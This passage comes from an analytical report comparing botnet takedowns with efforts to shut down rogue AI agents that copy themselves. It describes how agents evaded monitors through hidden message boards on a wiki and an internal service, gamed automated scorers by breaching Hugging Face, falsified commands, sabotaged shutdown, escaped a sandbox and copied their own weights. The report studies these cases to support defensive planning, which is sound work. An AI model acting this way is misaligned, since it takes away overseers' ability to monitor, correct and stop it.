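Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had already been seized in December. If every seized booter had the same 52% chance of returning, the probability that all nine would return a second time would be 0.52⁹, or about 0.3%. A better explanation is that the December seizures had removed the operators most inclined to quit. Two operators left openly, offering their domains and source code for sale or looking for programming work. Vu and colleagues likewise suggest that takedowns may mainly drive out people with little commitment to the business.

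The calculation assumes that police chose their second set of targets without regard to how determined the operators were. The police probably targeted the larger and more active sites, so the true contrast may be smaller.

Operators also showed signs of learning. The second time, the nine booters that were seized twice relaunched a median of one hour after registering a domain, and operators had begun to use fewer American registrars, which cooperate with American police. But the numbers are too small for a statistical test, and operators took longer overall to return in May than in December.

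The surviving booters came back as ordinary websites with no better technical protection, usually under almost the same name. Their new domains attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones. The December action had left a smaller group of more persistent operators, as simple selection predicts. New, smaller booters then replaced the lost attacks, but none gained a large share of the market. After the 2018 seizures, by contrast, the big surviving booters had grown by absorbing their competitors' customers.

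### How common each design is

To test whether takedowns select for stronger designs, researchers would need to know what share of botnets used each design each year. No such yearly data seems to have been published. The closest available is a snapshot of the 45 botnets that the security company Damballa was tracking in April 2013. Nadji and colleagues classified these botnets by what the malware did when its usual servers disappeared.

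| Backup | Botnets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 56% |
| A fixed list of extra domains | 17 | 38% |
| A domain generation algorithm | 2 | 4% |
| Peer-to-peer | 1 | 2% |

The researchers count 42 of the botnets as having no contingency plan. That includes 17 with a fixed list, which defenders can seize along with the main domains.

Only three botnets in the sample, or 7%, had a backup that would have required more than seizing a known list. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere between about 1% and 18%, even if the 45 were a random sample. The sample was not random, because Damballa identified botnets by their control domains and could have missed one that relied entirely on P2P and used no domains.

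The number of malware families known to use DGAs has grown. *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020), a survey, describes a study by Plohmann and colleagues that covered 43 families. By 2022 the archive that grew out of Plohmann's work held generated domains for more than 80, according to *Monitoring Security of Enterprise Hosts via DNS Data Analysis* (2022). But an archive keeps families that have died out, so its total can only rise. It also doesn't count the families without a DGA that appeared over the same years, so the share of families using DGAs could have fallen even as their number grew.

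The 2022 paper also states, as background, that operators developed DGAs in response to police takedowns. Many papers on botnets open with a similar claim, and *Marked for Disruption* says that an incomplete takedown lets operators return with something more resilient. Neither paper tests its claim, and the earliest DGAs are older than the large police operations.

There is even less information on dead drops. Researchers have described individual botnets that use them, including Kimwolf, but those descriptions aren't enough to calculate a rate.

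### What the number of control servers measures

Spamhaus publishes a half-yearly count of the C2 servers it identifies. Its *Botnet Threat Update July to December 2025* (2026) reported a 24% rise, and its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reported the sharpest fall since 2023. The rise alone might suggest that the takedowns of 2025 had backfired, but the later fall makes that less clear.

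| Half-year | C2 servers identified | Change |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 15,226 | −9% |
| January–June 2024 | 14,248 | −6% |
| July–December 2024 | 13,720 | −4% |
| January–June 2025 | 17,258 | +26% |
| July–December 2025 | 21,425 | +24% |
| January–June 2026 | 14,952 | −30% |

Neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence about resilience. An operator who keeps one server for six months adds one to the count. If defenders remove the server every week and the operator replaces it each time, the same botnet can add 26. Effective takedowns can therefore raise the count, while a general move to P2P would lower it, since a pure P2P botnet has no central server to count.

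The totals also include servers running tools originally made for testing a company's security, which criminals use too. In the first half of 2026, these tools accounted for 39% of the servers among the 20 most common kinds of malware. Servers for one such tool, Cobalt Strike, fell from 3,451 to 1,110, while those for Sliver, a free alternative, rose from 1,904 to 3,008. Spamhaus could not say whether successful disruption or a change in criminals' tactics caused Cobalt Strike's decline. Sliver's gain was less than half of Cobalt Strike's loss, so criminals switching to Sliver could explain only part of the decline.

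A single campaign can move the figures. Control domains under .ru went from 97 to 3,726 in the second half of 2025, and Spamhaus attributed nearly all of the increase to ClearFake, malicious code planted on hacked websites. It thought attackers might prefer Russian domains because Western police can't easily reach them. That would be selection for a safer location, but the number dropped to 630 in the next six months.

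The counts for particular kinds of malware are more useful. In November 2025 police took down servers used by Rhadamanthys, which steals passwords, and by VenomRAT, whose alleged developer they arrested. Spamhaus hoped the arrest would push VenomRAT out of its top 20. VenomRAT stayed in, though its servers fell from 185 to 113, a drop of 39%, which is not much more than the drop in the overall total. Rhadamanthys, which had 604 servers and no arrests, dropped out of the top 20. The last program on the list had 65 servers, so Rhadamanthys must have lost at least 89% of its own. Vidar, another password stealer, gained 96 servers in the same period, so it replaced at most a small part of that loss.

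How well Latrodectus seems to have recovered from its takedown depends on when it was measured. It came back after its May 2025 takedown and had 370 servers in the second half of that year, which made it a good example for critics of takedowns. Six months later, it had also dropped out of the top 20.

### Other reasons why botnets might look tougher

Researchers mostly study famous botnets, which often became famous because they recovered from a takedown. In a 2012 review of highly publicised takedowns, David Dittrich concluded that criminals would keep making their systems more resilient and takedowns more expensive. A botnet that shut down for good, without publicity, after its first server went offline would not have been in that review. Ife and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has a related bias because police do not choose targets at random, so its lessons may not apply to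 botnets the police left alone.

Timing biases the measurements in the other direction. Police and companies are most likely to act when a botnet is causing unusual harm, and unusually high harm tends to fall even without a takedown. Downloads of Upatre, for instance, peaked just before the arrests in Moscow.

Copied code can spread a design without any pressure from defenders. If the author of a popular malware kit adds a DGA, every buyer gets one, including buyers who have never heard of a takedown. An analyst who then counts botnets will find dozens of new ones with DGAs, all resulting from one programmer's decision. An operator who offers a booter's source code for sale when quitting can spread a design in the same way.

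Antivirus companies and rival criminals also put pressure on operators, probably more steadily than the police do. Dorkbot's operators replaced almost all of its files every week. This made the malware harder to recognise, and Symantec's systems gave it lower danger scores than Dridex or Upatre. Replacing the files would not have protected a control server from seizure, however. Competition explains other changes, such as how Aisuru hides from rival malware that would remove it from a device.

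The hardest problem is the lack of an untreated comparison group. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) examined AbuseHUB, a Dutch scheme to help internet providers deal with infected customers. Infections in the Netherlands fell faster than average after the scheme started, but they were also falling in the comparison countries, many of which had their own anti-botnet programmes. The study could not tell how much of the Dutch improvement was due to AbuseHUB. The difficulty is greater for takedowns, because a global botnet affects every country and its operator's competitors all learn of the takedown from the news.

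### Ranking the evidence

The evidence is strongest for operator learning. For Conficker, GameOver Zeus and Kimwolf, researchers could compare the malware before and after defenders acted. The changes came within weeks and countered the method the defenders had used. None of the large statistical studies provides evidence this direct. But these cases come from a handful of botnets that researchers thought worth analyzing, so they show that some operators learn from takedowns, but not how many do.

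The second is displacement, which probably accounts for more of the recovery in spam and attacks than learning does, because renting a server or switching suppliers takes far less work than a redesign. But totals alone don't show whether the activity comes from customers who moved or from newcomers who would have arrived anyway. The evidence is convincing where researchers could follow the machines or the malware, as when TrickBot's operators reinstalled Emotet or when Aisuru took over Rapper Bot's devices.

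The evidence for selection among designs is the weakest. No study has shown that botnets with simple control channels disappear faster than others, and several observations suggest otherwise. After years of takedowns, most botnets in the 2013 snapshot still had no real backup, and the flawed version of Sality kept running alongside the corrected one. The booters provide better evidence for selection among operators. However, persistence is a trait of the operator, and a persistent operator can run a botnet with a very ordinary design.

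### Data that would separate the three

Even a reliable yearly figure for each design would not show whether takedowns selected for resilient botnets. Suppose 10 out of 100 botnets use P2P, and a year later about 20% do. Here are three invented histories that lead to that share.

| What happened | Centralised | P2P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedowns removed 50 centralised botnets | 40 | 10 | 50 |
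| Ten operators converted their botnets to P2P | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Somebody published a P2P kit and 12 newcomers used it | 90 | 22 | 112 |

The first is selection. The second is learning if the operators were responding to takedowns, and the third may have nothing to do with takedowns. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track botnets individually, including small ones that nobody attacked, and record each one's control design, approximate size, any action against it and the date it died. They could then compare survival rates between designs and check whether operators redesign their botnets more often after a takedown than at other times.

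Measuring displacement also requires information about customers and devices. Vu and colleagues had some of this information because police redirected the seized booter domains to a page the researchers ran. Of the 653,000 internet addresses that visited, a quarter tried more than one seized booter, which means many customers already knew of an alternative. Records from seized servers could show whether the same customers later appeared elsewhere.

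When police have several cases ready and can't act on all of them at once, they could in principle create a comparison group by drawing lots for the order. The botnets still waiting would show what happens without a takedown. British police came close to this with a milder measure. From December 2017 to June 2018 they bought Google advertisements, shown only in the United Kingdom, that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on other countries continued to rise. A lottery among botnets would give a less clean result, because operators still waiting could learn from the first takedown and change their designs before their turn.

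## How rogue AI agents resemble botnets and how they differ

A bot can only do what its operator has programmed or ordered, whereas an AI agent may work around a missing server or a changed password in a way nobody programmed. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, a program that carries out the actions the model selects, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results so that the model can select the next action. An agent is rogue if it runs without the permission of anyone entitled to control it, whether a criminal runs it on other people's machines or nobody directs it at all.

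### Where the model runs

Training a language model produces its weights, a large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model, so how hard it is to stop a rogue agent depends largely on who has the weights.

Many agents use a hosted model, whose weights stay on the developer's servers. The agent's harness can run on almost any computer, but it has to call those servers for every decision. If the developer blocks those calls, the agent stops, much as a bot does when it loses its only control server. A botnet's operator can rent another server, whereas the agent's user would have to open a new account or switch models.

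Other agents use open weights, which anyone can download and run on machines they have rented or broken into. These copies do not need to contact the developer, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public, just as nobody could withdraw Mirai's source code.

A person, or the model itself, could also steal the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable models, whose weights developers normally keep private. Stolen copies would be as independent of the developer as open-weight ones, but harder to run. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by the safety organisation Palisade Research, that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. They add that a capable system might reduce this need, for instance by training a smaller model to imitate the larger one.

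Defenders may not know which kind of agent they face. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or open weights. It therefore didn't know whether any developer could stop the agents. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

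### What an agent would need to survive

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues summarise it as the threat from autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Later work considers highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human direction. To last that long, such agents would have to set up and maintain their own machines, coordinate their copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection, and improve their methods as defenders adapted.

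Botnet operators already do all of this, mostly by hand. An agent with a human sponsor could leave some of it to the sponsor, but that might help investigators trace that person. An agent without a sponsor would have to do everything itself, and the threat models assume that it could pay for hardware or hijack it.

Renting chips would be expensive by a botnet's standards. Air and colleagues put the rent for the chips that run their largest open model at $5 to $8 an hour, or about $3,600 to $5,800 a month for one copy running continuously. Chips for the smaller models rent for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. XLab's estimate of Kimwolf's income from one bandwidth-sharing program comes to about five cents a month per device. Kimwolf can make money at that rate because its victims pay for the hardware and electricity. An agent on rented chips would have to earn more than 10,000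 times as much per machine to cover the rent.

An agent might be able to support itself, because it could commit more profitable crimes than relaying traffic. A tenth of what the average American victim lost to ransomware through Gootloader would pay for a machine to run a smaller model for more than three years. But the agent would then be doing the work of a ransomware gang and would attract the same police attention.

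AI systems' software and hacking skills had been doubling every seven or eight months. If that trend continues, highly autonomous cyber-capable agents would arrive roughly between 2028 and 2030. Early versions would probably not escape control and survive, because they would have to support themselves while people tried to shut them down. The agents at Hugging Face kept up an intrusion for several days in 2026, but they ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for.

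### What the replication tests found

The first tests of whether a model could copy itself measured the necessary skills separately. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new machines and persisting on those machines. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The institute's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But RepliBench never required a model to complete all the steps in sequence, and a model that is good at most of them can still fail at one.

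*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) set a stricter standard that also required a copy to persist and work in different computing environments. It found significant obstacles, including models' difficulty retaining context over a long task and making decisions as a group.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could break into a server, copy a model's weights and harness to it, and get the new copy to answer a question. The open-weight models in the test, all from the Qwen family, copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are hosted models with no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead.

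| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 36 | 29 (81%) |

Newer models did much better than older ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, while the version released nine months later succeeded in 81%. Developers have released stronger models since the test, so the best models would probably score higher now.

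In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave a copy of Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, and the new copies spread to Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. Such a chain of copies is therefore possible, but one demonstration isn't enough to estimate how often a chain would succeed.

In laboratory runs with the largest Qwen model, the success rate for repeated copying fell from 19% on the first machine to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each stage used a different security flaw, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the copies were worse at the task than the original.

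A population of agents grows only if each copy makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a 19% success rate, a copy needs more than five attempts to do that. It needs about 14 if refusals count as failures, since this model refused the task in 77 of 124 runs. Each successful attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 14 attempts in a day if failures took no longer. A 2024 report cited by Air and colleagues found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion.

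That calculation assumes the agent has enough servers to attack, and these would be hard to find outside a laboratory. The researchers built the targets, each with one easily exploited flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and told the agent where to find them. Every target also needed the right chips and enough disk space. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers with such chips would probably be the main obstacle. Mirai didn't have this problem because it could run on ordinary cameras and routers.

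### Whether a model would try

A model that can copy itself may not do so unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests. Researchers have provoked attempts under particular conditions, and Air and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. In another, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running.

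Researchers have also begun testing agents in conditions that resemble a takedown. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario where an automated process keeps removing services an agent has deployed, to see whether the agent copies itself in response.

These experiments don't show that current models have a lasting drive to spread. The more immediate case is a person telling an agent to replicate, where the model's own inclinations matter only if they lead it to refuse. Refusals give some protection, but anyone with open weights can train them away.

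Developers' safety rules now give replication less weight. Anthropic originally treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Both companies made these changes while test scores were rising.

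### The wiki used as a message board

OpenAI's agents took unauthorised action on other people's systems several times in 2026. OpenAI had not permitted these actions, but the agents were not rogue in the full sense because OpenAI had started them and could stop them.

Agents that OpenAI was apparently testing or training exchanged messages on a little-visited German programming wiki. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 self-chosen names posted about 18,000 messages in six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits. The agents shared test answers and advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors.

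*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting on the wiki on 24 May and that a moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. Two weeks later, activity grew sharply to about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, agents posted that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names that came last in the alphabet.

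The agents had been using the wiki as a dead drop, and they prepared a spare before they lost it. By the tests that apply to botnets, this was a response to the deletions, because it came while they were happening and was aimed at the moderator's method. It was also very easy, closer to the way Kelihos's operators replaced a lost network than to a redesign.

The moderator could remove pages but could not shut down the agents. Their activity stopped on 22 June, after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers who uncovered the case inferred that OpenAI had shut them down. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had written about it, and did not say when it had learned of it. A shorter burst of edits on another subject followed on 1 and 2 July, so whatever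 ended the activity in June did not prevent a repeat. Researchers later found traces of the agents on at least 12 more websites, according to Nolan, so blocking them on one site would have left them many others.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion grew out of tests of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for these tests and intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in earlier training runs had found ways to use a shared internal service as a message board and to reach the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team took the service offline. Rebuilding it cleared the message board, although the leaders of the response did not yet understand the board's significance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and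 by the next day agents had created another board by a different method.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and between 11 and 13 July they gained administrator access to parts of its systems. Many had tests that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a general way to deceive the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

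OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its own weights. The group grew because OpenAI kept starting new agents, some of which found the message board and joined. After an agent's run ended, other agents could still use its notes and stolen passwords. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents based on a different model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. A botnet takedown has the same weakness if it leaves a second piece of malware on the machines, as police found when TrickBot reinstalled Emotet.

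The account also describes no agent that tried to stop OpenAI from ending its run, but some agents tried to hide what they had done. METR found falsified commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small in scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the same falsified records could have misled a human investigator. This makes agents harder to detect, and a developer has no reason to shut an agent down until it detects a problem.

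Anthropic has disclosed incidents too. In September 2025 it detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which human operators used its hosted model to carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. In 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model escaped from an isolated test environment, but Air and colleagues report that it did not transfer its weights or replicate.

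### A botnet that consults a language model

Some criminals have begun to add language models to ordinary botnets. *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining* (Arghire, 2026) describes a botnet that steals passwords, relays traffic and launches denial-of-service attacks. The botnet uses Grok, xAI's model, to choose among predefined actions that help it stay on an infected computer.

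This is a small step towards an agent. The model can pick the most suitable action for a particular machine, but only from those the programmer included, and it doesn't redesign the botnet's control channels. The botnet also depends on xAI, which could cut off access to the model by closing the accounts involved, although the operator might obtain others or go back to fixed rules. For now, the model makes the malware more adaptable on each computer but doesn't make the botnet as a whole harder to take down.

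### The comparison

| | Botnet | Agents on a hosted model | Copies of open weights | Stolen frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one copy | A camera, phone or home computer | Almost any computer | One or two data-centre chips for the models tested | Probably many more chips |
| What has to be copied | A small program | The harness and instructions | The same, plus weights of up to about 119 GB in the tests | The same, plus weights that are probably larger |
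| Who can change the design | The operator | The agents or their user | The agents or their user | The agents or the thief |
| Who can be arrested | The operator | Whoever launched them, if anyone did so unlawfully | Whoever launched them | The thief, if human |
| Who can stop every copy | Sometimes the operator | The developer | Nobody | Nobody |

The largest practical difference is that rogue AI agents need special hardware. Ten thousand copies of the biggest Qwen model in the tests would need 20,000 high-end chips, which would cost $1.2 million to $1.9 million a day to rent. Mirai infected 600,000 devices at its peak, and its operators paid for none of them. Rogue copies of open weights would therefore probably be far fewer than the bots in a large botnet, though each could do much more. Their presence would also be more likely to be noticed, because a company that pays thousands of dollars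 a month for a server is more likely to check it than a family is to check its television box.

The size of the weights should also help defenders. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second and 13 hours at 20 megabits per second. A transfer that large would stand out on a home network but might not in a data centre, because the companies with suitable chips routinely move such files. The copies in the Palisade test also used different transfer methods and settings, so defenders could not have relied on one pattern. Agents that use a hosted model don't have to move any weights and can spread as easily as ordinary malware.

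### Redesign without an operator

A botnet's operator has to notice a takedown, write new code and get it to the bots. GameOver Zeus's operators took 13 days to make their first repair, and Kimwolf's operators moved to a blockchain two days after losing a domain. The AI agents could respond without waiting for a programmer. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within about a day of the tests resuming, and the agents on the wiki reacted while the moderator was still deleting pages.

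These changes were simpler than the ones botnet operators made, and agents are more likely to forget them. Unlike an operator, who remembers past takedowns, an agent starts each run with only what its weights, instructions and any stored notes contain. OpenAI found that the unauthorised messages usually began as one agent's notes to itself, which other agents then discovered. If defenders delete such notes, later agents may have to solve the same problem again.

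Training can make what an agent learns permanent, however. The agents that set up the second message board used a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed, and severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to that model. OpenAI's training may have carried a method over from one version to the next, as a botnet's operator does. A copy of open weights can't acquire a method this way unless somebody, or the agent itself, trains it further.

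*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent which copies its weights file produces a perfect copy, so copying alone does not lead to Darwinian evolution. Selection could still occur if some models, harnesses or hiding places survived takedowns better than others. To evolve further, agents would have to produce successors that differ from themselves. The paper investigates this by having models write the code and training material for their offspring, but the models it rebuilds in each generation have at most about 1.2 million parameters, while the smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade tests has 27 billion.

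### Arrests and shared goals

If a person releases a self-copying agent, police can arrest that person, but the copies may continue. Mozi kept spreading for two years after its creators' reported arrest, even though it only followed fixed rules, and an agent could also keep adapting. If nobody released the agent, there is no one to arrest for releasing it, although police might still prosecute people who knowingly sold it computing power. Defenders would then lose one of the few measures that seem to have lasting effects on botnets.

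Unlike bots, AI agents may have goals of their own, but copies of the same language model may not share them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that they do. A stable set of goals may depend on an agent's memory and context as well as its weights, so copies with identical weights could have different goals. Each copy's goals may also refer only to itself, in which case what happened to the others would not matter to those goals.

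The same paper also cites tests by Palisade Research that point the other way. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine", rather than "yourself", be shut down. The researchers also tried telling it that the machine held its only copy. *How to Count AIs* takes the results to suggest that some models extend their self-interest to their copies. But a model that reacts to such small changes in wording may be responding more to the phrasing of its instructions than to any stable concern for its copies.

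The Hugging Face agents cooperated, but not reliably. METR found that some put their own tests at risk by running experiments to give the group information, and that one agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. OpenAI describes others that declined to join because they judged the attack unethical, and a few that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. One agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code did so after another posted "GO".

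That would not have worked on a bot that checks signatures. The agents had no secure way to tell whose instructions to trust, which made it easy for one agent to recruit others. It also left their board open to false messages, a weakness Storm shared.

### Whether one company can stop them

Agents on a hosted model depend on one company more completely than almost any botnet has depended on one server. OpenAI could end its agents' runs without seizing a domain or asking a foreign court for help, but it did not find everything at once. It stopped the tests soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July it had shut down all known work involving that family of models and locked the weights. Six days later, on 29 July, it found and shut down one more version that it had missed on its own computers.

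The longer delay came before the alert. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to agents in one of the tests but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had covered these tests.

No company has that power over open or stolen weights. Defenders would have to find each copy or act through something the copies still shared, such as a cloud provider. In the Palisade tests, some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous machine, so they depended on a public website that could have blocked the download. Most copied the whole file from the previous machine and needed nothing more from outside once it had arrived.

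## Planning the shutdown of agents spread over many machines

Nobody can switch off every copy of open or stolen weights at once, so a first attempt to shut down agents running on them would probably miss some. The attempt's effect would then depend on how fast the surviving copies could replace the ones defenders had removed.

### How long the survivors need to recover

Suppose an agent has *N* copies, and the number doubles every *D* days. A shutdown leaves a fraction *s* of them running, and these go on doubling at the same rate. After *t* days the number of copies is

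*N* × *s* × 2^(*t*/*D*)

This equals the original *N* when 2^(*t*/*D*) = 1/*s*, so the population recovers after

*t* = *D* × log₂(1/*s*) days

| Copies removed | Recovery if copies double every 3 days | Recovery if copies double every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 30 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 100 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 199 days |
| 99.9% | 30 days | 299 days |

The doubling times are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how fast rogue agents spread outside a laboratory. But for any doubling time, removing 99% of the copies gives defenders only twice as much time as removing 90%. They could gain the same time by removing 90% and making the survivors take twice as long to double, for instance by patching the flaw the agents use to break in.

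The formula could be wrong mainly because hardware is limited. Suppose copies occupy all 1,000 suitable servers that they can break into. Defenders remove 900 copies but leave the servers vulnerable. The other 100 copies double every three days at first, then more slowly as free servers become harder to find. On the standard curve for growth towards a limit, they need 19 days to reach 900, twice as long as they would with unlimited servers. If the defenders also patch 600 of the servers they clean, the population cannot exceed 400.

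The formula also fails when there are only a few copies. Suppose each copy independently has a 1% chance of escaping the shutdown, and the outbreak ends if none escapes. With 50 copies, the chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. With 500 copies, it is less than 1%. Real copies would not escape independently, since several hidden at the same hosting company would probably survive together. Even so, a small outbreak would be much easier to end completely.

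The survivors may also spread at a different rate from the copies that defenders removed. They will spread more slowly if they escaped because they rarely look for new machines, but they may spread faster if they escaped because they had better methods.

### Finding every channel and cutting them together

The attacks on GameOver Zeus in 2012 show why defenders should find every channel before cutting any of them. The second attack captured about 97% of the bots but still failed because the researchers had not dealt with the backup domains.

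OpenAI had a similar gap in its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face intrusion, leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely monitoring agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

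Defenders could adapt the laboratory test that Nadji and colleagues used on malware. They would run a captured copy of the agent on an isolated network, block its channels one at a time and record what it tried next. The test would be less reliable than it is for malware, which follows a list or formula that a programmer wrote. An agent can find a route it didn't try in any test run, so defenders might have to cut more channels than the test identified.

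Once defenders know the channels, they should cut them all at once, as they did against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Glassworm in 2026. This requires many organisations to keep the plan secret, and a leak almost ruined the GameOver Zeus operation. Agents could make secrecy harder if they had access to the networks defenders use to coordinate.

Cutting communications would also achieve less against some agents than it does against bots. A Sality bot that has lost its peers gets no new orders, and an agent on a hosted model stops when it loses its connection to that model. But an agent running its own copy of an open-weight model can carry on alone, although it can no longer share what it learns with other copies. Defenders have to take away its hardware to stop it.

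### Closing the way back in

The Rapper Bot takedown left the devices it freed as insecure as before, so rivals took over some of them. Emotet's operators used infections that police had not removed. The same thing happened on a small scale at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents based on one model regained administrator access with material left by agents based on another.

After removing an agent from a server, defenders need to patch the flaw it came through, replace any passwords it could have read and delete its notes. Before deleting the notes, they should save a copy for investigators, which may reveal other machines and channels.

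Botnets also show the limit of this rule. Conficker infected millions of computers even though a patch was already available. Companies that own data-centre chips are fewer and easier to reach than the owners of home computers, but an agent may be able to break in through more than one flaw. In the Palisade Research tests, the copies had to exploit a different flaw at each stage of the chain, and some succeeded.

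### Keeping up the pressure

Repeated shutdowns can work even if none is close to complete. If defenders act every *i* days, the population shrinks as long as each shutdown removes more than a fraction 1 − 2^(−*i*/*D*) of the copies. The table again uses a doubling time of three days.

| Time between shutdowns | Share each one must remove to stop growth |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 21% |
| 5 days | 69% |
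| 10 days | 90% |
| 30 days | 99.9% |

A defender who removes a quarter of the copies every day therefore does better than one who removes 99% once a month. If shutdowns five days apart each remove 90% of the copies, 10,000 copies fall to about 100 in 20 days. If the survivors adapt and later shutdowns remove only 60%, the number grows by about 27% every five days.

The best evidence that defenders can work at this speed comes from Microsoft, which could find and disable a new TrickBot server in under three hours. But such work is hard for people to sustain. Microsoft aimed to keep it up for a few weeks, and many of the volunteers who blocked Conficker's domain names for longer burned out. Automated tools could do some of the searching, but somebody would still have to check that a suspicious server held a rogue copy before cutting off the customer using it.

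### Agreements made before the crisis

Conficker's defenders had to quickly persuade more than 100 domain registries to help, but they knew when the worm would start using the new domain names. Defenders against a rogue agent would not have a known date to plan around, and they would need help from companies including cloud providers that had never dealt with such a request.

According to players in a series of exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, the US government had no plan in 2025 for shutting down agents spread over many machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which 50 people played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts.

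In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world.

The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they needed China's help at once to lock down networks if rogue agents were responsible. They suggested opening a private channel to Beijing beforehand and building tools to trace an AI attack quickly. They also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

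In every session, players wanted to shut down particular systems rather than everything, but they didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether the government could shut them down. They expected to depend on the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them abroad. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet services by then, so defenders would need a separate way to communicate.

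These exercises are good evidence of what officials would look for and fail to find, but weaker evidence of what would work, because the designers scripted what the agents did and no one tested the players' ideas against the agents.

Agreements have limits too. Some registries in the Conficker case refused to act without a court order, and a cloud provider in an unfriendly country may refuse altogether. Some players worried that security and civil rights could suffer if governments required shutdown switches in many kinds of networked products. An attacker who learned to operate such a switch could use it as a weapon.

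### Acting early or acting completely

Most of these rules take time to follow, and a population of agents may double several times while defenders prepare. In the 2000s, Paul Vixie advised watching botnet operators without disturbing them until the police were ready. That made sense for a botnet of stable size, but waiting could be harmful when agents are spreading quickly.

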